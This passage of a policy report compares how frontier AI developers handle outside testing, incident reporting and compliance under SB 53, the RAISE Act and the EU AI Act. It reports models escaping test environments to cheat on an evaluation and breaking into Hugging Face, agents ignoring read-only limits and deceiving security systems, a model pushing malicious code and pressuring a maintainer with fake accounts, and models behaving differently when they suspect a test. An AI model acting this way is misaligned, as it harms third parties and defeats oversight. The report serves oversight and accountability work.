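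The security company Irregular tested Astra separately, without public internet access. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in Irregular's hardest test set, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's Critical definition depends on such targets, so Irregular's results alone might not have led to a Critical rating. The two sets of targets weren't the same, so effort may explain only part of the difference.

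xAI tested Grok Code Fast 1 on a public set of 40 hacking challenges, using a simple setup that let the model run code. The model solved 22.5 percent of them. Lighter testing may have been reasonable for a weaker model, but a low score from a simple setup is less reassuring than the same score after a determined effort to get the model to succeed.

### Who tests from outside

OpenAI named four organizations that tested Astra's capabilities and behavior before release. They had different kinds of access.

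| Tester | Subject | Access | Main limitation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK AI Security Institute | Harmful actions in simulations; features that could help Astra evade monitoring | Included Astra's raw reasoning | Too little time to finish its tests of monitoring during longer tasks |
| Apollo Research | Deception and sabotage | Three days, with reasoning visible for two | Astra often mentioned that it might be in a test |
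| SecureBio | Biology | Pre-release versions, including one without refusal training | Couldn't establish whether Astra's best plan for evading screening would work in practice |
| Irregular | Cyberattacks | Isolated environments without public internet | No successful attacks on fully hardened targets |

Apollo had only short access to Astra, which limited what it could conclude. It found low rates of misbehavior, but Astra's outputs mentioned being evaluated in 41 percent of samples at one setting and 51 percent at a higher one. Apollo therefore does not consider its results substantial evidence either way about whether Astra is aligned.

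The UK institute found behavior that OpenAI's own tests might have missed. OpenAI reported that Astra was better than its predecessor at staying within its authorized scope. In the institute's simulated hacking exercises, however, Astra sometimes attacked software outside the exercise, for example by creating fake identities to get malicious code accepted. It attacked targets on the simulated internet in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out. The institute doesn't know how much Astra's suspicion that the setting was simulated affected its behavior.

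Other developers have disclosed less about outside testing. Google didn't name the outside testers of Gemini 3, and Mowshowitz objects that readers therefore can't ask the testers to confirm what Google reports. xAI at first named the UK institute as a tester of Grok 4's hacking ability. According to the AI Lab Watch post, xAI removed the name in August 2025 without announcing this but kept the claim that third-party tests showed limited ability.

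Martino Lena notes that Anthropic gave the UK institute no access to Mythos 5.1 before release. A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company. Lena thinks good faith, commercial judgment or outside pressure could explain either decision.

Withholding access from the institute wasn't in itself a breach of SB 53, which doesn't require outside testing. The Code normally requires it, but doesn't give the UK institute the right to do it. The institute can therefore examine one company's model before release and have no early access to a competitor's, even when both companies are following the law.

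## Incident reporting: what each company counts and whom it tells

Developers publish their safety frameworks and system cards, but they report incidents to regulators in confidence. The public hears about an incident only when the company, the victim, an official or an outside researcher reveals it. The public may therefore be unable to tell a developer that has reported every incident from one that has reported none.

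The legal definitions also make companies hard to compare. In July 2026 two OpenAI models broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI reported the attack to the EU's AI Office, but California said it didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

### What the laws count as an incident

SB 53, in the California Legislature's text, recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights without authorization, and this results in death or bodily injury;
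- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Under SB 53, a developer whose frontier model weights are stolen has to tell California only if someone is hurt as a result. The bar for a materialized catastrophic risk seems to be even higher, because the law reserves that term for risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The only incident that can count without actual harm is a model deceiving its developer.

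A developer must report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report can be short. The state's form must have fields for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model.

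New York's RAISE Act will use the same four definitions from 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's text. But the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. That period can start as soon as a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a company probably can't gain time by delaying its conclusion that one has. California's reporting period starts when the developer "discovers" the incident, a word SB 53 doesn't define. New York can also fine a large developer up to $3 million for a repeated failure to report, three times California's maximum.

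The AI Act defines a serious incident by its consequences. Under Article 3, an incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Article 55 requires a report "without undue delay" but does not specify a number of days. *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets deadlines for signatories of its safety chapter based on the harm.

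| What the model's involvement led to | First report due |
| --- | --- |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

These periods run from the day the company becomes aware that its model was involved. The company must report even if it suspects only a reasonable likelihood that its model caused the harm. After the first report, it sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident. Within 60 days of resolving it, the company sends a final report that includes a root cause analysis.

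The Code also requires signatories to look for incidents in sources such as media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases, and to make it easier for users and other outsiders to report problems. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it identifies critical safety incidents but doesn't specify where to look.

The Code sets a separate deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches, but the Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't mention them. The Code's glossary says the Act's definition prevails if the two conflict. A signatory could therefore argue that it doesn't have to report a breach unless the breach also leads to one of the harms listed in the Act. The AI Office could reply that the company promised more when it signed. The law firm Latham & Watkins lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the Code leaves unanswered.

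The Code defines a "near miss" as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. A signatory that classifies an event as a near miss has to report data on it only when reporting a serious incident that seems connected to it.

### One event under four rules

Suppose a developer is testing how well a new model can hack. The model gets out of the test environment, enters another company's systems and copies some files. Nobody comes to harm, and the repairs cost $2 million.

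| Rule | Does the developer have to report it? | Deadline if so |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 | Only if the model deceived its developer and this showed materially increased catastrophic risk | 15 days |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Same test as SB 53 | 72 hours |
| AI Act alone | Only if the intrusion led to a listed harm, such as serious harm to property | "Without undue delay" |
| Code of Practice | Probably, as a serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |

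Whether the incident must be reported in California depends on the clause about deception. The clause's exception for tests might not help the developer, because a test of hacking skill isn't designed to make a model deceive the people running it. But a model can escape through a software flaw without deceiving anyone. Even if it did deceive its developer, $2 million in repairs is far below the $1 billion in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, so the state would have to argue that the escape showed a much worse incident had become more likely.

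Small changes to the facts can change whether a company must report an incident and how soon. If the intrusion disabled a hospital's computers and a patient died, the event would almost certainly count as a loss of control under SB 53. The Code would still require a first report within five days because of the breach, or within two if the disruption was serious and irreversible. If the files instead contained Europeans' medical records, the case for a report under the AI Act would be stronger because the Act refers to fundamental rights. The result in California would stay the same, since the theft of records isn't a bodily injury.

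### Who heard about the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face from 9 to 13 July 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the models had broken out of a secure test environment to cheat on an evaluation. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack without knowing who was behind it. On 16 July it published a security disclosure saying it had told law enforcement. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

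OpenAI also told the AI Office about the attack, according to Herbosch's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) and Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Neither seems to give a date, so it is unclear whether the AI Office first learned of the attack from OpenAI directly or from the company's public announcement.

The date matters because OpenAI has signed the Code. If it first realized its models were involved on 16 July, when Hugging Face published its disclosure, its first report was due by 21 July. If it knew on 13 July, the report was due by 18 July, three days before the public announcement. At the end of July, Fortune wrote that key dates were still missing. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI met the deadline.

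Lawyers also disagree about whether the AI Act covers the attack, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. One difficulty may be that the attack happened during an internal test, while the Act mainly regulates models on the EU market. The Commission considers some models in internal use to be covered, and the Code's commitment on incidents covers the "entire model lifecycle". Herbosch considers the attack reportable but warns that future incidents may not be. This is plausible because a model could escape in the same way without causing any of the harms listed in the Act's definition.

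California decided that the attack didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom should not have vetoed SB 1047, Wiener's earlier and broader bill. OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen SB 53 after the attack, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

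The state's reading is reasonable, but others are possible. The models got around OpenAI's controls, and SB 53 lists a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight as one route to catastrophe. But the attack injured nobody, and the law's wording about deceptive techniques is an awkward fit for what happened. It isn't known whether OpenAI filed a report in California anyway. If it didn't, the difference between what it told EU and California officials is evidence about the two laws, but only weak evidence of the company's attitude to either.

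### OpenAI's other incidents

Reports of several other incidents involving OpenAI's models came out between July and September 2026. The table shows who is known to have heard about four of them.

| Event | What happened | Who is known to have heard, and when |
| --- | --- | --- |
| German website, May | Thousands of agents, allowed only to read the site, posted about 18,000 messages on it | The public, from a report on 4 September; accounts of what OpenAI told the AI Office conflict |
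| RubyGems, May | Agents targeted an online software registry; outside researchers say they tried to exploit a security flaw | The public, from those researchers on 11 September; the AI Office knew by 18 September but had no formal report |
| Medicare portal, June | An agent broke into an Australian government data portal | The Australian government, in September |
| GitHub, by July | A pre-release model got out of its test environment and posted on the code-sharing site | The public, from OpenAI on 20 July |

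In the RubyGems case, a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal incident report, although it was in contact with the AI Office. Euractiv's headline presents this as a failure to follow EU rules, but the article more cautiously notes that the Act isn't clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it couldn't confirm the attempted exploit. OpenAI probably had nothing to report if its account is right, and the event may have been only a near miss even if the researchers are right.

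Sources conflict on whether OpenAI reported the German website case. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying on 7 September that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI. Euractiv wrote eleven days later that OpenAI had not reported this case. The spokesperson may have meant the report on Hugging Face. Euractiv's account is probably more reliable because it is more specific about which incidents OpenAI reported, but the evidence isn't strong enough to say firmly that OpenAI failed to report this one.

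Euractiv suggests that OpenAI reads "serious incident" fairly narrowly, since the only event it is known to have reported formally is the most serious one. That reading is defensible for the German website, where agents disobeyed instructions and deceived the site's security systems but don't seem to have caused any harm the Act lists. It would be harder to defend for the Medicare portal, because an intrusion into a government health system could affect people's privacy. It isn't known whether OpenAI reported that case to the AI Office.

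OpenAI's delay in reporting the Medicare breach didn't necessarily break either of the laws compared here. Companies report to California under SB 53, and to the AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities under the Code. Neither requires a company to tell a government elsewhere that a model has entered that government's systems. Australia's prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

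OpenAI may also not have known about some of these events at the time. Outsiders uncovered the RubyGems case about four months after it happened. If OpenAI's staff hadn't recognized what the agents were doing, they couldn't have reported it. That would fit Vaughan's idea of structural secrecy, in which information gets lost inside an organization without anyone hiding it. It would also be a failure of the monitoring that the Code requires. In September OpenAI announced an internal framework for reporting incidents faster, which suggests it thought its process had been too slow.

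OpenAI may instead have reported the attack on Hugging Face because it was already public. Hugging Face had published its disclosure and gone to the police before OpenAI announced its role, so OpenAI could hardly have kept the attack quiet. The public didn't learn until September about the two cases from May, which OpenAI seems not to have reported formally. There are too few cases to tell whether OpenAI reported the attack because of its seriousness or its publicity.

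### Nineteen cases or eighty

OpenAI has disclosed many incidents that it may not have had to report. It described the GitHub case a day before it took responsibility for the Hugging Face attack (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). It later disclosed six more incidents (CBS News, *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*). By 16 October it had disclosed 19, most of them from May or June (Fortune, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, 2026).

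OpenAI describes the 19 cases as misalignment, which Euractiv explains as models taking unexpected actions. This doesn't match any legal category. It is broader than the definitions in SB 53 and the AI Act because a case can count without any harm. But if a model followed a criminal's instructions to shut down a power grid, the event could be a serious incident under the AI Act and wouldn't count as misalignment.

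California's complaint against OpenAI, which CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) covered in November, cites 80 incidents. That figure and the earlier count of 19 probably measure different things. OpenAI chose which cases to publish and how to group them. The German website could be one case, or thousands if each agent counted separately. California is trying to show a pattern, so it has a reason to count more finely and include less serious events. The state has also subpoenaed OpenAI and may have seen unpublished records. The complaint came about a month after the count of 19, so it could also include later cases.

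The gap shows that the number of published cases depends heavily on who is counting, not that OpenAI hid 61 incidents. This makes it hard to compare OpenAI with a developer that has published none.

### Anthropic and the UK test

A recent Anthropic model also gained "unauthorised access" to three outside organizations in the summer of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes a Euronews report. That report, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), first revealed that the AI Office had sent information requests to both Anthropic and OpenAI that autumn. Both companies had already given the Office documents voluntarily, but the Office judged the documents insufficient. By 6 December the Commission was assessing the companies' replies, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic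 replies as probes loom* (2026).

Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office information before the Office sent its formal request, but it isn't known whether Anthropic also filed a formal incident report. The disclosure doesn't imply that it did, because a company can hand over documents without accepting that an event meets the legal definition of an incident.

More detail is public about a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 internet access and ran it without its cyber safeguards. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

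The UK AI Security Institute later replayed the scenario in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). Telling the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test didn't make it attack less often. Yet when asked separately about such an attack, the model often described it as harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also more often described the situation as a test, so their better behavior may not carry over to real use.

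Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) calls the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", which is unusually blunt language for a company to use about its own product. But AISI ran the test and already knew what had happened, so Anthropic could not have kept the incident secret. The assessment is therefore better evidence of how openly Anthropic discusses a known incident than of whether it would disclose one that nobody else had seen.

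Anthropic probably had no duty under California's SB 53 to report the event. The law covers incidents involving a developer's model even when someone else is running it, but deception counts only if it is aimed at the developer, and this model deceived a stranger. The case for reporting is stronger under the Code, because its deadline for cybersecurity breaches includes cyberattacks and it covers models used by others. Anthropic could argue that a failed attack isn't a "serious" breach.

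### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

As of early December 2026, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI don't seem to have published comparable accounts of incidents involving their own models. They may have had no incidents, failed to notice them, kept them quiet, or reported some in confidence. The table shows the reporting rules for each company and what the public knows.

| Developer | Time limit in the EU | Incidents made public |
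| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | The Code's 2 to 15 days | 19 cases published by the company by mid-October, plus cases that outsiders revealed |
| Anthropic | The Code's 2 to 15 days | The UK institute's test; access to three outside organizations |
| Google DeepMind | The Code's 2 to 15 days | None known |
| xAI | The Code's 2 to 15 days | None known |
| Meta | "Without undue delay" | None known |

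Meta is not bound by the Code's deadlines because it refused to sign. It could take three weeks to report a cyberattack by one of its models and argue that the delay was justified, while a signatory that took as long would miss the Code's deadline by more than two weeks. In California, any of the five companies that has a frontier model must report within 15 days.

The statutory definition of an incident applies whatever a company's framework says. But each company decides how hard to look for incidents, who judges whether an event qualifies, and what to tell the public beyond the legal minimum. OpenAI has disclosed the most to the public, at least since July. It was also under the most pressure, so its rivals might publish more if they faced a similar scandal.

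Judging companies by how many incidents they disclose would penalize those that disclose more. OpenAI disclosed 19 cases and xAI disclosed none. OpenAI may have monitored its agents more closely and so found more misbehavior, or it may have had more incidents, or both. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing how many agents each company ran, what access the agents had, and how closely staff watched them.

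Companies also have legal reasons to be careful about reporting incidents. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission doesn't treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, much as European data-protection law doesn't automatically punish a company for reporting a data breach. But the Commission's position doesn't bind a California court, and the lawsuit there may discourage other companies from volunteering information.

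### What California's first summary could show

A Commission spokesperson said that OpenAI did not report RubyGems to the AI Office. No similar evidence exists for most of the other cases. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records requests, and New York will do the same. Nobody outside the companies and the authorities can say, for instance, how many reports Google has sent California, if any.

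The state's first annual summary should fill in a little of this. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists it as due to the Legislature on 1 January 2027. The Office of Emergency Services must anonymize and aggregate the reports and leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, according to Counsel Stack's copy of the law.

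The summary could give the number of incidents the Office reviewed, perhaps divided by kind. It could also separate incidents in internal use from the rest, since each report must include whether the incident involved internal use. It probably won't allow a comparison between companies. Readers might recognize an incident from the news if the Office described it in enough detail, but the Office would then have reason to cut the detail.

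A total of zero reports would be consistent with either full compliance or widespread failure to report. Most of SB 53's definition of an incident requires death, injury or a catastrophe, so a compliant developer could have had many escapes and break-ins in 2026 without a reportable incident. The state's view of the Hugging Face attack also makes a low number more likely.

A number above zero would be more informative, but it could overstate how many incidents developers had to report. The Office may review reports from the public, and the law encourages developers to report incidents with smaller models voluntarily. The summary might count these together with mandatory reports. If it separates them, a confirmed case of a model deceiving its own developer would be important news, because the developer would have conceded that the deception materially increased catastrophic risk.

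New York's first summary isn't due until 1 January 2028. Because the two states use the same definitions, most incidents that developers report in one should also be reported in the other, at least for models that operate in both. A large difference between the two totals for 2027 would suggest that developers, or the two offices, were applying those definitions differently.

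## Whether cost, technical capacity or commercial interest fits the pattern

Cost explains little of the difference in how the largest developers comply, because the required documents and tests cost little compared with training a frontier model. Gaps in the science mostly explain weaknesses that all the companies share. Commercial interest fits more of the remaining differences, but nearly all the evidence for it also has an innocent explanation.

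### What compliance costs

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of what the final AI Act or SB 53 costs a frontier developer. The closest is The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), which priced the European Parliament's draft of the Act because it was the strictest version under negotiation. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the total comes to about €1.4 million:

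- €640,000 for five extra staff to run internal evaluations for a little over five months;
- €410,000 for outside evaluators;
- €360,000 for technical documentation and a quality management system.

The Future Society put the total investment in such a model at nearly €2 billion, so compliance would add about 0.07 percent to the cost. For a model trained with a hundredth of the computing power, it would add 1.34 percent.

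The estimate is probably too low for today's rules. It predates the Code of Practice and assumes that the company already has a team that attacks its models to find weaknesses. The Future Society also used the result to argue for stricter rules. But even if the true cost were ten times higher, a company releasing ten models a year would pay €140 million a year. That is less than 1 percent of Anthropic's annualized revenue in early 2026, which Gallagher puts at nearly $20 billion.

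A critic of regulation also arrived at a low estimate of compliance costs. In *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) asked several language models how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply with an early draft of the RAISE Act. Their answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours for the first year and from 280 to 1,600 for each later year. At $300 an hour, the highest first-year estimate comes to less than $850,000. Language models' guesses are weak evidence, and *How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S* calls compliance estimates in general "notoriously unreliable". But Rinehart was arguing that policymakers play down these costs, so he had no reason to prefer a low figure.

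*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) repeats much higher estimates that complying with the AI Act could account for up to 17 percent of an AI system's cost and could cost as much as €400,000 for some types of system. Both estimates cover AI systems, such as a program that screens job applicants, and not the duties on general-purpose models. The 17 percent estimate dates from 2021, before the Act included any duties on those models.

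Companies do complain about the cost. *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) draws on 15 interviews with companies and civil society groups. The themes it identifies include high compliance costs and an unfair burden on small firms. They also include two commercial strategies, "calculated non-compliance" and the use of compliance as a competitive advantage. The interviews were anonymous and covered the whole EU AI Act, so they can't show which of these themes apply to frontier developers.

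Safeguards are probably the expensive part of compliance, and these estimates mostly leave them out. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, OpenAI said in August 2026 that stronger security for training and testing its models had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no figure. The delays don't support the cost explanation, because rich companies have as much reason to avoid them as poor ones.

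### Whether richer companies do better

If cost were the main reason compliance differs, companies with more money should comply better. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) allows a rough test. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence the institute collected up to 3 June 2026. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades. The table shows the overall result and four of the six areas.

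| Company | Overall (out of 4.3) | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability | Information sharing | Existential safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | B | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C- | B- | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | F | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | D- | D | F |
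| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | D- | F |

Google and Meta are much richer than Anthropic and OpenAI but rank below them. Alibaba is far larger than Z.ai, another Chinese developer, but their scores are almost identical. The bottom of the table fits the cost explanation better, since DeepSeek and Mistral are much smaller than the American companies.

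xAI's low grade is hard to blame on poverty, since a company that can afford to train Grok 4 can pay people to test it. Yet the Future of Life Institute found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" there. xAI also fell from fourth place to seventh since the previous edition, in winter 2025, while Meta rose from sixth to fourth. Changes in wealth are unlikely to explain such opposite moves in about half a year.

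The index is a crude measure of compliance, because most of its indicators, such as military contracts, watermarks and benchmark scores, aren't legal duties. The Chinese companies also may not owe the same duties as the others. Some indicators already include behavior that one might want to test, since a company gains credit for signing the EU Code, for its stance on regulation and for answering the institute's survey, which four of the nine companies didn't submit. The institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so readers can't check how far the experts disagreed. One of the experts founded Encode, the advocacy group that sponsored SB 53.

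Training-data summaries are a better test, and the small open developers Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative got the best grades on them. That counts strongly against cost as the explanation for how well developers comply with this duty. A small project that publishes its data has fewer secrets to protect and less reason to fear a lawsuit, which is consistent with commercial interest being the cause but doesn't establish it. Mistral came last in the safety index, but its summaries did about as well as Anthropic's. This is evidence against money or general competence deciding how well companies comply, because companies should then keep roughly the same rank from one duty to the next.

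### Where the science runs out

Some duties depend on questions that nobody can answer yet. Anthropic's thresholds for biological weapons are an example. Anthropic's models now pass most of the biology tests that the company can run quickly, so Anthropic says it can't make a strong case that the risk is low. But passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends.

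Anthropic has had similar trouble with its threshold for automated AI research. It revised the wording in April 2026 and again in July, when it admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". In the July edit, Anthropic decided that the threshold wouldn't be crossed if AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it down, so that overall progress stayed constant.

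Other duties, such as describing internal governance, only require a company to make a decision and write it down. The Future of Life Institute says it remains unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement. Explaining a change to a framework or listing the websites a company crawled most also requires no new science.

The safety index gives some support to this division. No company scored above a D+ in existential safety, which covers plans for controlling very advanced AI and depends heavily on unsolved problems. In governance, which depends mostly on companies' decisions, grades vary more, from B to F. The comparison is imperfect because a company can't score below F, and the existential safety grade also covers simpler things, such as support for outside researchers.

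Where the science is missing, companies still have to judge how to respond, and technical limits don't explain their choices. Anthropic says it adds safeguards when it can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI has no definitive test for long-range autonomy, and it assumed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that capability.

### Pressure on Anthropic's staff

The best inside evidence of commercial pressure is *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post from February 2026 by Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The old policy required protection against theft by state-backed attackers for any model that reached certain levels of ability in weapons development or AI research. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that a model would reach those levels within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build the protection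 in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or doing something almost as costly.

A finding that a model had crossed the line could have badly damaged Anthropic. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and similar pressure to judge that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls.

Karnofsky was defending a change he had pushed for, and a story about the old policy's harmful effects helped his case. But his account is also an awkward admission about his own employer, which makes it more credible. It shows that the pressure existed at one developer, though it gives no example of a decision the pressure changed.

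The pressure came from the strictness of the commitment, since a company has no reason to deny that a model has crossed a threshold if crossing it has no consequences. SB 53 could have a perverse effect because it makes companies follow the frameworks they write. A company that attaches a costly safeguard to a threshold, unlike one that attaches none, gains a reason to find that its models fall short of it.

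Karnofsky also describes a commitment that worked even though it was commercially inconvenient. He believes Anthropic's models became much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons because the policy had made this a public goal. Reaching it required many teams with other priorities to cooperate. He concludes that commitments work best when they are ambitious but achievable.

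### The dropped promise to pause

Anthropic removed the pause commitment from its policy on 24 February 2026. It gave three reasons: the tests were too ambiguous to persuade anyone else to act, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company couldn't meet the highest requirements alone. On the last point it cited the research organization RAND, which considers the strongest level of security for model weights "currently not possible". Anthropic also argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

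On the commercial reading, Anthropic dropped the promise when keeping it came close to hurting its business. Gallagher reports that the company's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME it couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". On the innocent reading, a unilateral pause would have done little for safety, and admitting this was better than leaving in place a promise the company wouldn't honor. Both readings predict the same decision at the same time, so the decision alone can't show which is right.

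GovAI's researchers point out that the promise was always weaker than it looked. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" involving a reckless rival. The second version widened the exception to cover any developer about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The researchers already doubted that Anthropic would pause. They think dropping the promise makes the company more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, but they value the new Risk Reports and note that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. Their view of the change went from rather negative to more positive.

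The change did not break any law, because Anthropic had moved its duties under SB 53 into a separate compliance framework two months earlier. The change is evidence of how a developer treats costly promises it is free to withdraw.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Several companies now tie their commitments in different ways to what their competitors do. The Future of Life Institute says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some cited competitors.

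| Company | Condition | What the company may or must do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | It may loosen its own requirements |
| Google DeepMind | Rivals' comparable models are no better protected against theft | It may accept weaker security |
| Anthropic | It has a clear lead with a highly capable model | It must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained |
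| Anthropic | All rivals with such models can make that argument | It must match or exceed their safeguards, and delay if necessary |
| Anthropic | One rival has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could add at similar cost | It must make a significant effort to match it, but need not delay |

OpenAI added its clause in April 2025. To use it, the company would have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, judge that overall risk wouldn't rise meaningfully, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

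OpenAI's clause allows it to lower its standards when a rival is careless, while Anthropic's clauses raise its standards when rivals are careful. Anthropic's approach may be no stricter in practice, because its standards start lower. Anthropic also decides for itself whether it is in the lead, and concedes that it will often lack the information to tell.

Such clauses fit the commercial explanation, since a company that matches its rivals does not fall behind them. A company that cared only about safety might write them too, if it believed that falling behind would leave less careful developers in the lead. What a company does when a clause's condition applies will be more useful evidence. If Anthropic had a clear lead and delayed a profitable model, for example, commercial interest would be hard put to explain the delay. None of the companies seems to have publicly invoked one of these clauses.

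### Lobbying and conduct

If companies resist the law mainly for commercial reasons, those that lobbied against a bill might comply worst once a similar one passes. The positions in the table come mostly from the Future of Life Institute's records up to late 2025. SB 1047 is the broader California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024.

| Company | Position on state bills | Conduct under the laws |
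| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Endorsed SB 53; cautiously supported SB 1047 after changes | Moved its SB 53 duties into a thinner document than its own policy |
| OpenAI | Lobbied against SB 53; opposed SB 1047 | Wrote a second document of the same kind; later asked for a stronger SB 53 |
| Google | Opposed SB 1047; the trade group TechNet, which represents it, opposed SB 53 | Uses one framework; published Gemini 3 Pro's EU summary more than seven months late |
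| Meta | Opposed SB 1047; opposed the RAISE Act through affiliated groups | Uses one framework and names the officials who approve releases |
| xAI | Its chief executive, Elon Musk, publicly supported SB 1047 | Replaced its framework without publishing a reason |

The companies' positions on the bills predict their conduct poorly. xAI's head supported the strictest of these bills, yet xAI has the clearest apparent breach of SB 53. Meta fought state bills and now has a framework that is more specific than OpenAI's about who decides. Five companies are too few to show that lobbying and conduct are unrelated, but these cases are a reason not to infer one from the other.

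Anthropic's support for SB 53 could reflect conviction or a wish to burden its rivals. Supporting the law wasn't wholly convenient for Anthropic, since a legal duty is harder to drop than a voluntary one. But Anthropic then limited its legal duties by writing a thinner framework for the law.

Meta objected that SB 1047 was too broad and could hinder innovation. A company can object to a bill and still obey the law that passes, and Meta's conduct so far is consistent with this. Opposing the bill also served Meta's interests, since the bill would have imposed duties on its models.

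OpenAI's position changed the most. On 21 August 2026, a month after it took responsibility for the attack on Hugging Face, it asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. The change would require developers to monitor those models for serious incidents and strengthen their cybersecurity throughout development. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes Darren Kimura, an outside executive, as saying that smaller competitors might struggle to absorb such costs. OpenAI was already paying for these safeguards, so a law requiring them would mostly burden other developers.

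The request was also narrow. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI wanted the monitoring to look for conduct that could get past another organization's security and expose its confidential information. That would cover the Hugging Face attack, but it might not cover the agents that posted thousands of messages on a German website, or a model that deceived only OpenAI. Constantin also reports that Meta disclosed a breakout similar to OpenAI's within days, so at least one Meta incident is on the public record.

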